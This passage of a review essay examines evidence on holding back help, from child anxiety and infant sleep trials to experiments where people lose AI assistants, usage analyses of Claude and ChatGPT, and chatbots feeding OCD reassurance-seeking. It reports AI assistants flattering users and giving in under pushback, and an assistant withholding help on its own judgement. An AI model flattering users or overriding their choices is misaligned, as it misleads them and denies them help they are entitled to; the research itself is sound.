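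It is harder to tell whether the children improved because their parents accommodated less. Accommodation fell in both groups, and it fell further with SPACE, as the theory predicts. But nobody trained the CBT parents to accommodate less, so some of their drop probably happened because less anxious children ask for less. SPACE also taught parents to be more supportive while they accommodated less, so the trial cannot show whether answering fewer of the girl's texts would work without the letter and the kind words, or whether the kind words would work alongside a dozen replies a day.

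*Moderators of response to child-based and parent-based child anxiety treatment* (Lebowitz, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, 2021) used machine learning on data from the same children to find out who did better with which treatment. The program was given 39 characteristics measured before treatment, including how much the family accommodated, but accommodation was not among those it selected. If SPACE works by cutting accommodation, one might have expected the families who accommodated most to gain the most from it.

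One characteristic it did select was the parent's negativity, which observers had rated while parent and child worked on difficult puzzles. By the parents' ratings of anxiety, children of less negative parents improved more with CBT, while children of more negative parents improved more with SPACE if they also had higher levels of the hormone oxytocin. Children who happened to get the treatment the model predicted would work better for them improved by about 4.5 points more on the parents' questionnaire than those who got the other one. On the children's own questionnaire the difference was about one point, which could be due to chance. The researchers had also picked the characteristics using the same children on whom they tested the predictions, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. The result is at best a hint that teaching parents to respond differently helps most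 when they had been responding badly.

### Giving children something to do alone

Camilo Ortiz, a psychologist at Long Island University, asked children what they would like to do without their parents' help, rather than asking which help parents should withdraw. *A Novel Independence Intervention to Treat Child Anxiety* (Ortiz and Fastman, 2024) describes a short treatment built on activities that children do on their own and that are somewhat hard for their age, such as taking a bus or cooking dinner.

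The activity need not relate to the child's fear. In ordinary CBT, a boy who is afraid of the dark would spend gradually longer periods in a dark room. In Ortiz's treatment, he might go to the shop for onions. The idea is that a child who often handles uncertainty, and sometimes makes mistakes, comes to expect that he can cope in general. His parents, waiting at home, get practice at not rescuing him.

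Ortiz and Fastman treated only a handful of children. They used a multiple-baseline design, tracking each child's anxiety for a different length of time before treatment. If every child improves only once treatment begins, the passage of time is a less likely explanation. They reported improvements, but the design cannot rule out that the children responded to a therapist's attention or to the family's hopes. The next step would be a randomized trial against CBT. The treatment deserves attention meanwhile because it gets parents to step back with the child's agreement, which SPACE does not require.

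### Letting babies settle themselves

Most parents first hold back help deliberately at night. An eight-month-old, for example, might wake crying four times and fall asleep again only if a parent rocks it. Trials of infant sleep training are the closest thing to a direct test of whether graded non-response harms babies.

The largest of these studies took place in Melbourne and involved 326 babies whose parents reported a sleep problem at seven months. Nurses taught one group of parents two methods. In controlled comforting, parents wait gradually longer before going to the crying baby. In camping out, a parent sits beside the cot until the baby sleeps and moves further away over about three weeks. The control families received the usual care. At twelve months, 39% of the trained families still reported a sleep problem, compared with 55% of the control families. At two years, fewer of the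 trained mothers than the control mothers had symptoms of depression.

*Five-Year Follow-up of Harms and Benefits of Behavioral Infant Sleep Intervention* (Price and colleagues, 2012) reports on 225 of the children at age six. The two groups did not differ in emotional health, behaviour, stress, closeness to their parents or signs of disturbed attachment, and they no longer differed in sleep. The nurses offered the methods without requiring anyone to use them, and some control parents probably read about them elsewhere, so the comparison understates any effect of the methods, good or bad. Nearly a third of the families had also dropped out.

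Gradisar and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral Interventions for Infant Sleep Problems*, ran a much smaller trial in Australia but measured more outcomes. They randomly assigned 43 babies aged six to sixteen months to graduated extinction (a form of controlled comforting), bedtime fading (putting the baby to bed later so that it is sleepy), or a group whose parents received only information about sleep. Babies in both treatment groups fell asleep faster than those in the information group, and those in the graduated extinction group also woke less in the night. The babies' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, did not rise. A year later, the researchers assessed attachment with the Strange Situation and found no significant difference between the groups.

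With around fourteen babies in each group, only a very large effect on attachment would have shown up. Critics also point to a New Zealand study by Middlemiss and colleagues (2012), in which 25 babies stopped crying by the third night of a sleep programme but their cortisol stayed as high as before. That study had no control group and no measurements from home, so it cannot show that the programme caused this.

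The two trials suggest that parents who want to sleep can respond more slowly at night to a baby over six months old without doing lasting damage. They don't show that crying is good for the baby. Bedtime fading helped babies fall asleep faster without asking parents to ignore them, which counts a little against Kohut's view that frustration produces the benefit. The Melbourne families gained partly because the mothers were less depressed. Their best reason to hold back was that the baby's care was already good enough and someone else in the house had needs, which any tired parent could also say.

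### Teaching parents to respond more

In a larger group of trials, researchers trained parents to be more sensitive, which sounds like the opposite of holding back. These trials also show whether sensitivity causes secure attachment or only accompanies it, which the attachment studies left open.

Van den Boom (1994) worked with 100 poor Dutch mothers whose babies were unusually irritable. She visited half of them three times when the babies were between six and nine months old and showed them how to read and answer their baby's signals. Part of her advice was to do less, such as staying quiet when the baby looked away. At twelve months, far more of the visited babies than the others were securely attached, and the visited babies explored more.

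Bakermans-Kranenburg, van IJzendoorn and Juffer (2003) combined 70 studies of such programmes in *Less Is More*. In randomized trials, training raised parents' sensitivity by about a third of a standard deviation and children's security by about a fifth. The programmes that raised sensitivity most also tended to raise security most, as one would expect if sensitivity contributes to security. The title refers to the length of the training. Programmes of fewer than five sessions raised sensitivity about as much as programmes of five to sixteen, and both did better than longer ones. Nobody randomly assigned families to long or short programmes, so the difference may partly reflect which families each programme attracted.

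The same group later developed a method in which a visitor films parent and child at home, then watches the film with the parent. The visitor stops it at moments when the child gave a signal, the parent answered and the child responded, and also points out when the child is exploring and needs the parent only to watch. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues (2023) combined the first 25 randomized trials of this method and found gains in parents' behaviour and children's security, but little effect on aggression and similar problems.

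These parents mostly began with low or ordinary sensitivity, so the trials cover the range where more sensitivity helps and cannot show the point beyond which it stops helping. The training also mainly taught parents to look before acting. A mother who learns to notice her baby's signals will comfort him more often when he cries and interrupt him less often when he turns away, so the same training can increase help at some moments and reduce it at others.

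### How the adults held back

In the successful methods, the adults stayed warm. SPACE parents told the child they believed in her while they withdrew, and parents who camp out at night are still in the room. The mother in Tronick's still-face experiment was also told to hold back, but she had to keep a blank face, and her baby became upset within a minute or two. The successful methods also usually included a warning if the child could understand one. The girl read about the change before Monday, whereas a child whose mother stops answering has to guess whether her mother is angry or in hospital.

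The adults chose small steps within the child's reach. A baby over six months can often fall asleep alone, and a ten-year-old can get through a morning without a text. Wood's tutor didn't need a theory of what a four-year-old can do, because the tutor adjusted to the child's last attempt, giving more help after a mistake and less after a success.

None of the trials tested these features separately. Nobody randomly gave the letter to half the SPACE families, or compared sudden with gradual withdrawal while keeping the warmth constant. Nor did any trial assign families to five different amounts of help, as it would need to do to find a peak. It is reasonable to copy the whole package, but the trials don't show whether one part would work without the rest.

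Most of the children in the treatment trials already had an anxiety disorder or a sleep problem, so their parents' help had failed. Some of the laboratory experiments included healthy children, but those lasted an hour. An anxious child whose parents stop reassuring her may improve because fear had kept her from doing things she could do. A child without that fear has nothing comparable to gain, and the trials are no reason to withdraw help from her as a precaution.

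Parents were the only adults researchers tried to help in these studies, and nobody held help back from them. They had come for help and could leave, and a therapist or nurse told them exactly what to do and stayed available while they did it. An assistant could act as the therapist did for a user who wants to stop asking it for reassurance, by helping her plan how to stop. The trials give much less support to an assistant that decides on its own to answer one message in twelve.

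## Experiments in which people got AI help and then lost it

Experiments with AI assistants mostly involve healthy adults and ordinary students, unlike the treatment trials with parents, and they test more directly whether help backfires. Researchers give some people an assistant, take it away, and compare their later work with that of people who never had it. If the help backfires, people should do well while they have it and then do worse alone, or give up sooner. Several experiments have found this pattern. Others, including the largest, found that people who had used AI did better on their own than those who never had it.

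### A tutor that gave hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a secondary school in Turkey in autumn 2023. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, the teacher gave a normal lesson, and the students practised on set problems, then sat an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

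The groups differed only in how they practised. Some students had their textbooks and notes, others had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest had GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor looked the same as GPT Base but had hidden instructions, designed with teachers, to give hints one step at a time and hold back the answer.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the textbook students, while the GPT Tutor students did about as well as the textbook students. These are relative differences, so if the textbook students had averaged 60 out of 100 in the exam, the GPT Base students would have averaged about 50.

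Of the assistants in this research, GPT Tutor comes closest to deliberately holding back, which seems to have prevented the harm. But *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against treating this as evidence that GPT Tutor improved learning. Students more than doubled their practice scores with it but ended up doing only as well as they would have with a textbook.

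The two versions also differed in accuracy. Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* that most GPT Base students just asked for the answer, which GPT Base got right only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions in its instructions. Some of the GPT Base students' losses may therefore have come from copying wrong answers, and a more accurate model would have prevented those losses.

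Students misjudged their own learning. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better than they had. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that even high achievers were too optimistic. A company that relies on user complaints may therefore be slow to notice this kind of harm.

### Adults who lost the assistant without warning

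In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, the solution to every problem in advance to avoid wrong answers. In their first experiment, 354 American adults worked through fifteen fraction problems online. For the first twelve, some had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning for the last three.

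On those three problems, people who had previously had access to the assistant solved 57%, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. The people who had lost the assistant also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so the researchers treated skipping as giving up.

The way the researchers selected participants exaggerated the gap between the groups. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed many people who were bad at fractions from the control group, but equally weak people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The researchers kept 185 of the 191 people with the assistant and only 120 of the 163 without it.

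They fixed this in a second experiment with 667 adults, whom they screened with easy problems before anyone had help. The gap in correct answers shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was small enough to be chance. In a third experiment, with 201 adults and reading comprehension questions, the gap in correct answers was larger (76% against 89%), and those who had been given GPT-5 skipped more questions (8% against 1%).

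People who lost the assistant solved fewer problems in all three experiments, but the evidence that they also gave up sooner is less consistent. Giving up sooner would resemble the result with young children, who gave up earlier on a stuck box after an adult had finished a puzzle for them.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with GPT-5 said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems without AI, while those who had mainly asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so this does not show that hints do no harm. The 37 people who had GPT-5 but said they never used it solved 89%, well above the control group, although both groups had practised without AI. People who ignore an assistant may be more able or more determined to begin with, and so may people who mainly ask for hints.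 The groups' scores on the easy problems at the start did not differ significantly, but there were only three of these problems, too few to rule out a difference in ability.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. People chose whether to ask, so here too the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups. People's scores with the AI also overstated how well they would do without it, as the practice scores had in Turkey.

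### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a skill that people learn at work. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Some could use an AI assistant that had access to their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

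The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, describes how the researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the people who used AI into six groups.

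| How they used the assistant | Engineers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
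| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

With groups this small, one unusual engineer could change an average by ten points or more. The engineers also chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have both asked more questions and scored higher.

The seven engineers who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as those who had no AI. They ran into many errors and resolved them themselves, and Anthropic suggests that the engineers without AI also learned to debug this way. This fits Kohut's view that bearable frustration builds ability, although the errors were not randomly assigned.

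The two engineers at the top of the table fit that view less well. Like the delegators, they let the assistant write the code, and only then asked it questions. If larger studies confirmed their result, an assistant could do the whole job for a user who wanted to understand it and still leave her competent. It would not need to withhold part of the work from her, and the people at the bottom of the table might need some other kind of help.

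### When AI help raised unaided scores

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that ordinary ChatGPT helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. All the students then took a test without help. A week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without help.

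Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test, where the others averaged 56%. This difference of 0.28 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Their unaided essays were also rated somewhat higher.

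Part of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and excluding those who admitted it cut the gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the smaller gain measured then is more trustworthy.

Contractor and Reyes read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Most students used it to explain things, though 9% of the users had it do the work for them. Those students' first essays were rated far above the control group's, but when they wrote alone a week later, they had no advantage.

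The largest trial, reported by Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, followed 7,200 students in 55 classes from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and measured their exam performance over whole terms. The researchers encouraged university teachers to design their own AI tools and randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later. Some teachers built tutors that asked students questions, and others had AI play a client whom students had to interview. Most made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they could see an answer.

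Students in classes with these tools scored 0.32 of a standard deviation higher in supervised exams without AI when the researchers compared students, and 0.26 higher when they compared whole classes. The uncertainty range is wide, from almost nothing to about half a standard deviation. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who helped run the Turkish experiment, also worked on this one.

Students in the control classes could presumably use ChatGPT at home, so the trial measures what a well-designed tool adds to that access. It does not show that students learn more with AI than they would with no access to it.

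Smaller experiments have had similar results. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 study of 274 people, found a learning gain of 17% with maths help written by ChatGPT and about 2% with no help. A 2025 experiment by Kestin and colleagues, described in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), found that a specially designed AI tutor taught university physics better than an active-learning class did. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equal gains on the GRE, an American exam for graduate school, although Handshake AI, which has a stake in such results, paid for the study. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that adults did worse after losing an AI assistant, and those with less education kept a modest part of their gains.

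Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments and found that AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 of a standard deviation. The Turkish result is therefore less typical than its fame suggests. However, many studies in this field test tutors that researchers built for teaching, and some compare AI with another active way of learning, such as note-taking, rather than with students' usual study.

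### What differed

The choice of AI model does not explain the studies' disagreement very well. GPT-5, whose answers were all correct, left people worse at fractions, while the older GPT-4o left students knowing more about gene editing. People's reasons for working seem to matter more. Contractor and Reyes paid students for performance and warned them about a coming test. Liu and colleagues paid people the same amount whatever they answered. In Turkey, the practice problems counted towards students' grades, so copying an answer helped their grades immediately.

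Time spent studying is another likely cause. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone up to 35 minutes, and most students used all of it, though those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. When people can stop once the work is done, an assistant that finishes it also ends their studying. In a Chinese experiment that Contractor and Reyes describe, the students who lost most from AI finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI did as well as them in the exam. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study of logs from a commercial maths platform, also links AI to shorter study and weaker knowledge.

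The design of the help also matters, and the evidence for this is better because researchers have assigned the design. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which everyone had the same AI tool but researchers steered some people towards learning with it, for example by making it withhold answers or requiring them to take notes. In four of the six, the steered group scored higher afterwards, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results.

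Li and colleagues' explanation is that teachers design better tools than a central team can because they know their students. Their trial doesn't test this, because no class got a centrally designed tool for comparison. One teacher repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a chatbot that kept giving away the answers, so knowing the students was not always enough to produce the intended tutor.

### Showing people how much help they take

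Research cited in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) found that withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them rely on the system more, and that people got around the restriction by using an unrestricted assistant. The paper tests a way to reduce reliance while leaving every answer available.

In one experiment, 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and a full solution only when asked. Between problems, some people saw a message that described how much help they had been requesting and what it meant for their skills, and asked them to think about how well they understood the method. Others earned more points for using less help: ten for a correct answer with at most general guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the whole answer. Everyone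 then took a test without the assistant.

The message roughly halved the odds that someone asked for a full answer. It also raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half, which would take a person from 60% correct to about 69%. The researchers found no evidence that the points changed either result.

Among these designs, the message leaves the user the most authority, because she can still get the answer and knows that taking it may mean she learns less. Repeated reminders may annoy an adult who only wants her fractions done, but she can ignore them, which she can't do with a refusal. The result is also relevant to the students in Turkey who misjudged their own learning. If people hand over too much partly because they don't notice that they are learning less, telling them may remove some of the need to withhold help.

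### Flattery and company

An assistant can harm users in ways other than weakening a skill. Suppose the user who quarrelled with her sister asks an AI whether she was in the right, and it warmly agrees with her. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on this kind of flattering advice. People who received it were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than people whose AI did not flatter them. They also trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers as better, and were more likely to say they would use it again.

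The researchers suggest this may be because the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and said less about that person's point of view. If so, shorter or less finished replies would not help the sister, and the assistant would need to help in a different way. The experiments measured what people said they would do, which is weaker evidence than whether they actually called the sister. Still, people gave higher ratings to the AI that left them less willing to make peace, and the students in Turkey misjudged how much they had learned, so users' own judgement is a poor guide to how an assistant should behave.

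Loneliness is harder to study because it develops over months. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 adults who talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, and emotional dependence, meaning distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

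Across all groups, people ended the month very slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less. Every group had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People assigned personal conversations ended a little lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but a little less dependent on the chatbot. People who spoke to the chatbot were less dependent on it than those who typed, though this advantage faded among heavy users.

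People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. This finding has attracted the most worry, but it is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the kind of conversation and let each person choose how long to talk. Someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more, just as an anxious student may get more calls from his mother. Researchers could test for causation more easily with chatbots than with parents, because a chatbot's maker could randomly assign people to limited use or no use, while researchers cannot randomly assign mothers to overparent for a year.

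### Limits of the tests

Most of the harmful effects were found in short sessions with a test immediately afterwards. The experiments by Liu and colleagues took about 15 minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's engineers took their quiz minutes after the task. Some harm may last longer, since Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 randomized trial by André Barcaui that found lasting losses in performance among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. But Li and colleagues found gains over whole terms, so duration alone does not determine whether AI help leads to gains or losses.

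During a short experiment, people without AI get practice that people with AI miss. The resulting difference in skill is weak evidence about whether AI makes people lose skills they already have. Maier and colleagues cite a study of experienced doctors who, after months of using AI, found fewer growths in colonoscopies done without it, but the study did not randomly assign the doctors. Contractor and Reyes mention an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but had no effect on that of junior ones. Experience may therefore protect people, which would fit Winnicott's view that the right amount of help depends on what the person can already manage.

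Researchers also chose tasks that people do in order to learn, or that people quickly get better at with practice. Someone who asks an AI to plan a week of meals may not want to become a better planner, in which case her score without AI would measure something she does not care about.

The tests also take the assistant away, whereas a real user can usually keep it. For that user, whether a lost skill matters depends on how likely the help is to fail or disappear, which is a question for formal models. Removing the help may itself affect the result. Liu and colleagues took GPT-5 away without warning, and irritation could account for some of the skipping. In their second experiment they also gave the control group a sidebar and took it away, but it held only solutions that people had already seen, so losing it would hardly have annoyed anyone. SPACE parents warned their child before withdrawing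 help, but no experiment here compared sudden and expected withdrawal of AI help.

These experiments also did not test the gradual withdrawal that Winnicott described. Unlike the tutor in the block-pyramid experiment, GPT Tutor followed the same instructions whether a student was close to understanding or lost. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* reports no known earlier study of whether an AI tutor that holds back answers changes its help as a student stays stuck.

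## What deployed AI assistants do, and what their makers tell them to do

Researchers set the tasks in the experiments, but people at home ask an assistant about whatever is on their minds, including quarrels, love affairs and money worries. The companies that make the assistants hold most of the records of these conversations. They use software to sort the conversations into categories, so they can count patterns without anyone reading a user's messages.

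### Handing over a decision

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could disempower a user by leading her to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that isn't really hers, or act against her own values.

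One model discarded conversations irrelevant to these risks, and a more capable one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, the rating is mild if a user asks "should I send this now?" but still makes the decision, moderate if she regularly hands over significant decisions, and severe if she does so in many parts of her life. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test because the scale has only four levels.

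Severe cases were rare, with about 0.076% of conversations, or 1 in 1,300, carrying a severe risk of false belief. An unofficial summary, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, gives rates of severe risk of about 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

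In the action category, Claude most often supplied a complete script. It wrote romantic messages word for word and told some users to wait three or four hours before sending them. Sharma and colleagues describe about fifty cases in which people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, and some said "it wasn't me".

These users had asked for the scripts, usually repeatedly, so the assistant was not offering help before they requested it. A user's authority over her own affairs seemed a weak reason to refuse her request. Some users' regrets complicate that, because they let the assistant write a message and then found that they had wanted to write it themselves. Nobody knows how many others sent a script and were glad of it, since satisfied users have little reason to come back and say so. Users who regret it may not come back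 either, so Sharma and colleagues treat their counts of actual harm as a minimum.

The study provides little evidence about lost skills because Sharma and colleagues count only those a person needs to see the world accurately or to act on her own values. In their example, someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. By this standard, a user who can no longer tell her sister what she thinks has lost something important, but one who can no longer write a job application without help may not have.

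To find out how users felt about such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average when a user had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that the user had acted against their own values. People seem to object once they notice the problem, and it is hard to notice that one of your own beliefs is false.

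The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk also rose during that year, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but users may also have become more willing to confide, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Claude flattered or gave in to the user in 9% of these conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship scenarios built from these patterns, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users in relationship advice half as often as Opus 4.6.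 Other things changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the drop.

### A small group of heavy users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a similar analysis of emotional use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), alongside their randomized trial of chatbot use. The researchers ran automatic classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs such as a user seeking support or the assistant calling the user by a pet name. They concentrated on people who talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of them with people who had ranked among the top 1,000 for number of voice messages on at least one day.

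Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most users' rates stayed level or fell, and a small group's rose. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in those people's lives, such as a bereavement, had caused the rise.

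They also surveyed 4,076 users. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up, so they may not be typical.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, the figure Sharma and colleagues cite, that would be 1.2 million people. Limiting help for everyone to protect these users would affect more than 600 others for each person it was meant to protect.

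Other recent work describes dependence without measuring how common it is. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents in which AI agents failed people, 54 of which involve unhealthy dependency. In 49 of the 54, people came to rely on an assistant they confided in or consulted, which had little power to act by itself. In the other five, people depended on an agent's judgement and actions as it took over more of their tasks. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults blamed their feeling of dependence on constant use, the speed of the tools and handing tasks over. They felt that their abilities had weakened and that this had made them less confident. These are people's own impressions, which can be far from their test scores, as with the students in Turkey.

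### Asking again for reassurance

Clinicians have described one kind of dependence in more detail. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive, frightening thoughts and repeat certain acts to relieve the fear. Often the act is asking for reassurance.

Suppose a man drives home and wonders whether the bump he felt was a pedestrian. He asks a chatbot, which explains that hitting a person would have been unmistakable and that potholes are common. He feels better for ten minutes, then asks whether he would have noticed with the radio on. Each reply is sensible and kind, and he learns from each that he can get rid of the doubt by asking. Family accommodation works the same way, as when a wife confirms every evening that nobody was hurt.

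Dara Friars and Gráinne Flynn, psychiatrists in Dublin, raised the problem in a letter to a medical journal, *Generative AI Large Language Models and Reassurance-Seeking in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* (2025). According to a summary by the OCD Center of Los Angeles, they argue that a chatbot may reinforce the cycle of reassurance-seeking because it answers without limit and fits each answer to the person. *Why Using ChatGPT or AI for OCD Reassurance Can Make OCD Worse*, by a psychology practice, adds that a chatbot is available at any hour, replies almost at once and never becomes frustrated. The man's wife, by contrast, goes to bed, loses patience or notices that he has asked nine times. QOSHE's *ChatGPT and OCD are a dangerous combo* (2025) quotes the psychologist Lisa Levine, some of whose clients use ChatGPT compulsively. Some people with OCD report questioning it for hours.

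*Reassurance Robots* suggests that some people choose a chatbot because it has no competing demands. Of the 100 online posts about OCD and AI it studied, 31 described compulsions that involved AI. People used it to seek reassurance, to confess, and to make decisions such as what to wear or study. They often said they were trying not to burden family and friends. In Winnicott's account, a mother becomes less available because she has other things to do, and her child benefits from that. A chatbot doesn't become less available in this way.

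A therapist at Sheppard Pratt, an American psychiatric hospital, says that the more a person relies on AI to feel certain, the less they trust their own judgement. The therapist still thinks that rejecting the technology would be a mistake, and got useful ideas from an AI about what it can and can't do in treatment. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that some clinicians call a patient's use of AI an addiction, while others see benefits, such as a place to practise skills.

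All of this evidence comes from therapists and online posts. Therapists mostly see people for whom chatbots have become a problem, and people who post about OCD and AI are not a random sample. The psychologist Logan Smith is recruiting people for a study, *OCD, Suicide, AI*, to find out whether seeking reassurance from AI goes with more severe symptoms. Even if it does, the reason may be that people with worse symptoms ask for more reassurance. The clinicians' account is still plausible, because the treatment trials with parents support the same mechanism.

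The International OCD Foundation's *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD* (2026) recommends gradual steps similar to those in the trials. In it, a therapist encourages clients to set a timer when they want to ask for reassurance, starting at five minutes and lengthening the wait over time. Another exercise is to answer the fear with "maybe that will happen, maybe not". Clients choose the exercise and control its pace, unlike the girl whose parents cut down their replies to her texts.

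An assistant would find it hard to know when to do the same. The man's question about the bump is reasonable the first time, and only the repetition shows a problem. If he opens a new conversation for each question, an assistant with no memory of the others can't see the repetition. He could tell it in advance not to reassure him about driving, but he could also cancel that instruction at eleven at night, when he is most frightened and most needs the limit.

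### What the makers instruct

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long document that describes the character and conduct it wants from the model and that it uses in training. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, if someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it, Claude should just write it. This changes if she has said that she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is bad for her. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give it and also to care whether she has other support.

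This is the backfire reason, limited by the user's own view of what counts as harm. The constitution also contains the authority reason, since Anthropic tells Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives and not to be paternalistic. Users can change some defaults. For example, a user can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when she talks about her troubles, as long as there are no signs that she is in danger.

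OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI added a section on respecting real-world ties, meant to stop the assistant from encouraging people to isolate themselves or rely on it emotionally. OpenAI gave the section the highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build on its models can switch it off. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that, around the same time, the company began training ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment to it, with clinicians helping to define unhealthy attachment.

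OpenAI reports large improvements on its own tests. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut undesirable replies by 65–80%. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives scores for handling emotional reliance, where higher is better, of 0.507 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and 0.976 for the October version. OpenAI notes that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic. *Helping people when they need it most* also lists long conversations among the places where OpenAI's safeguards need strengthening, and the people most attached to ChatGPT are likely to have them.

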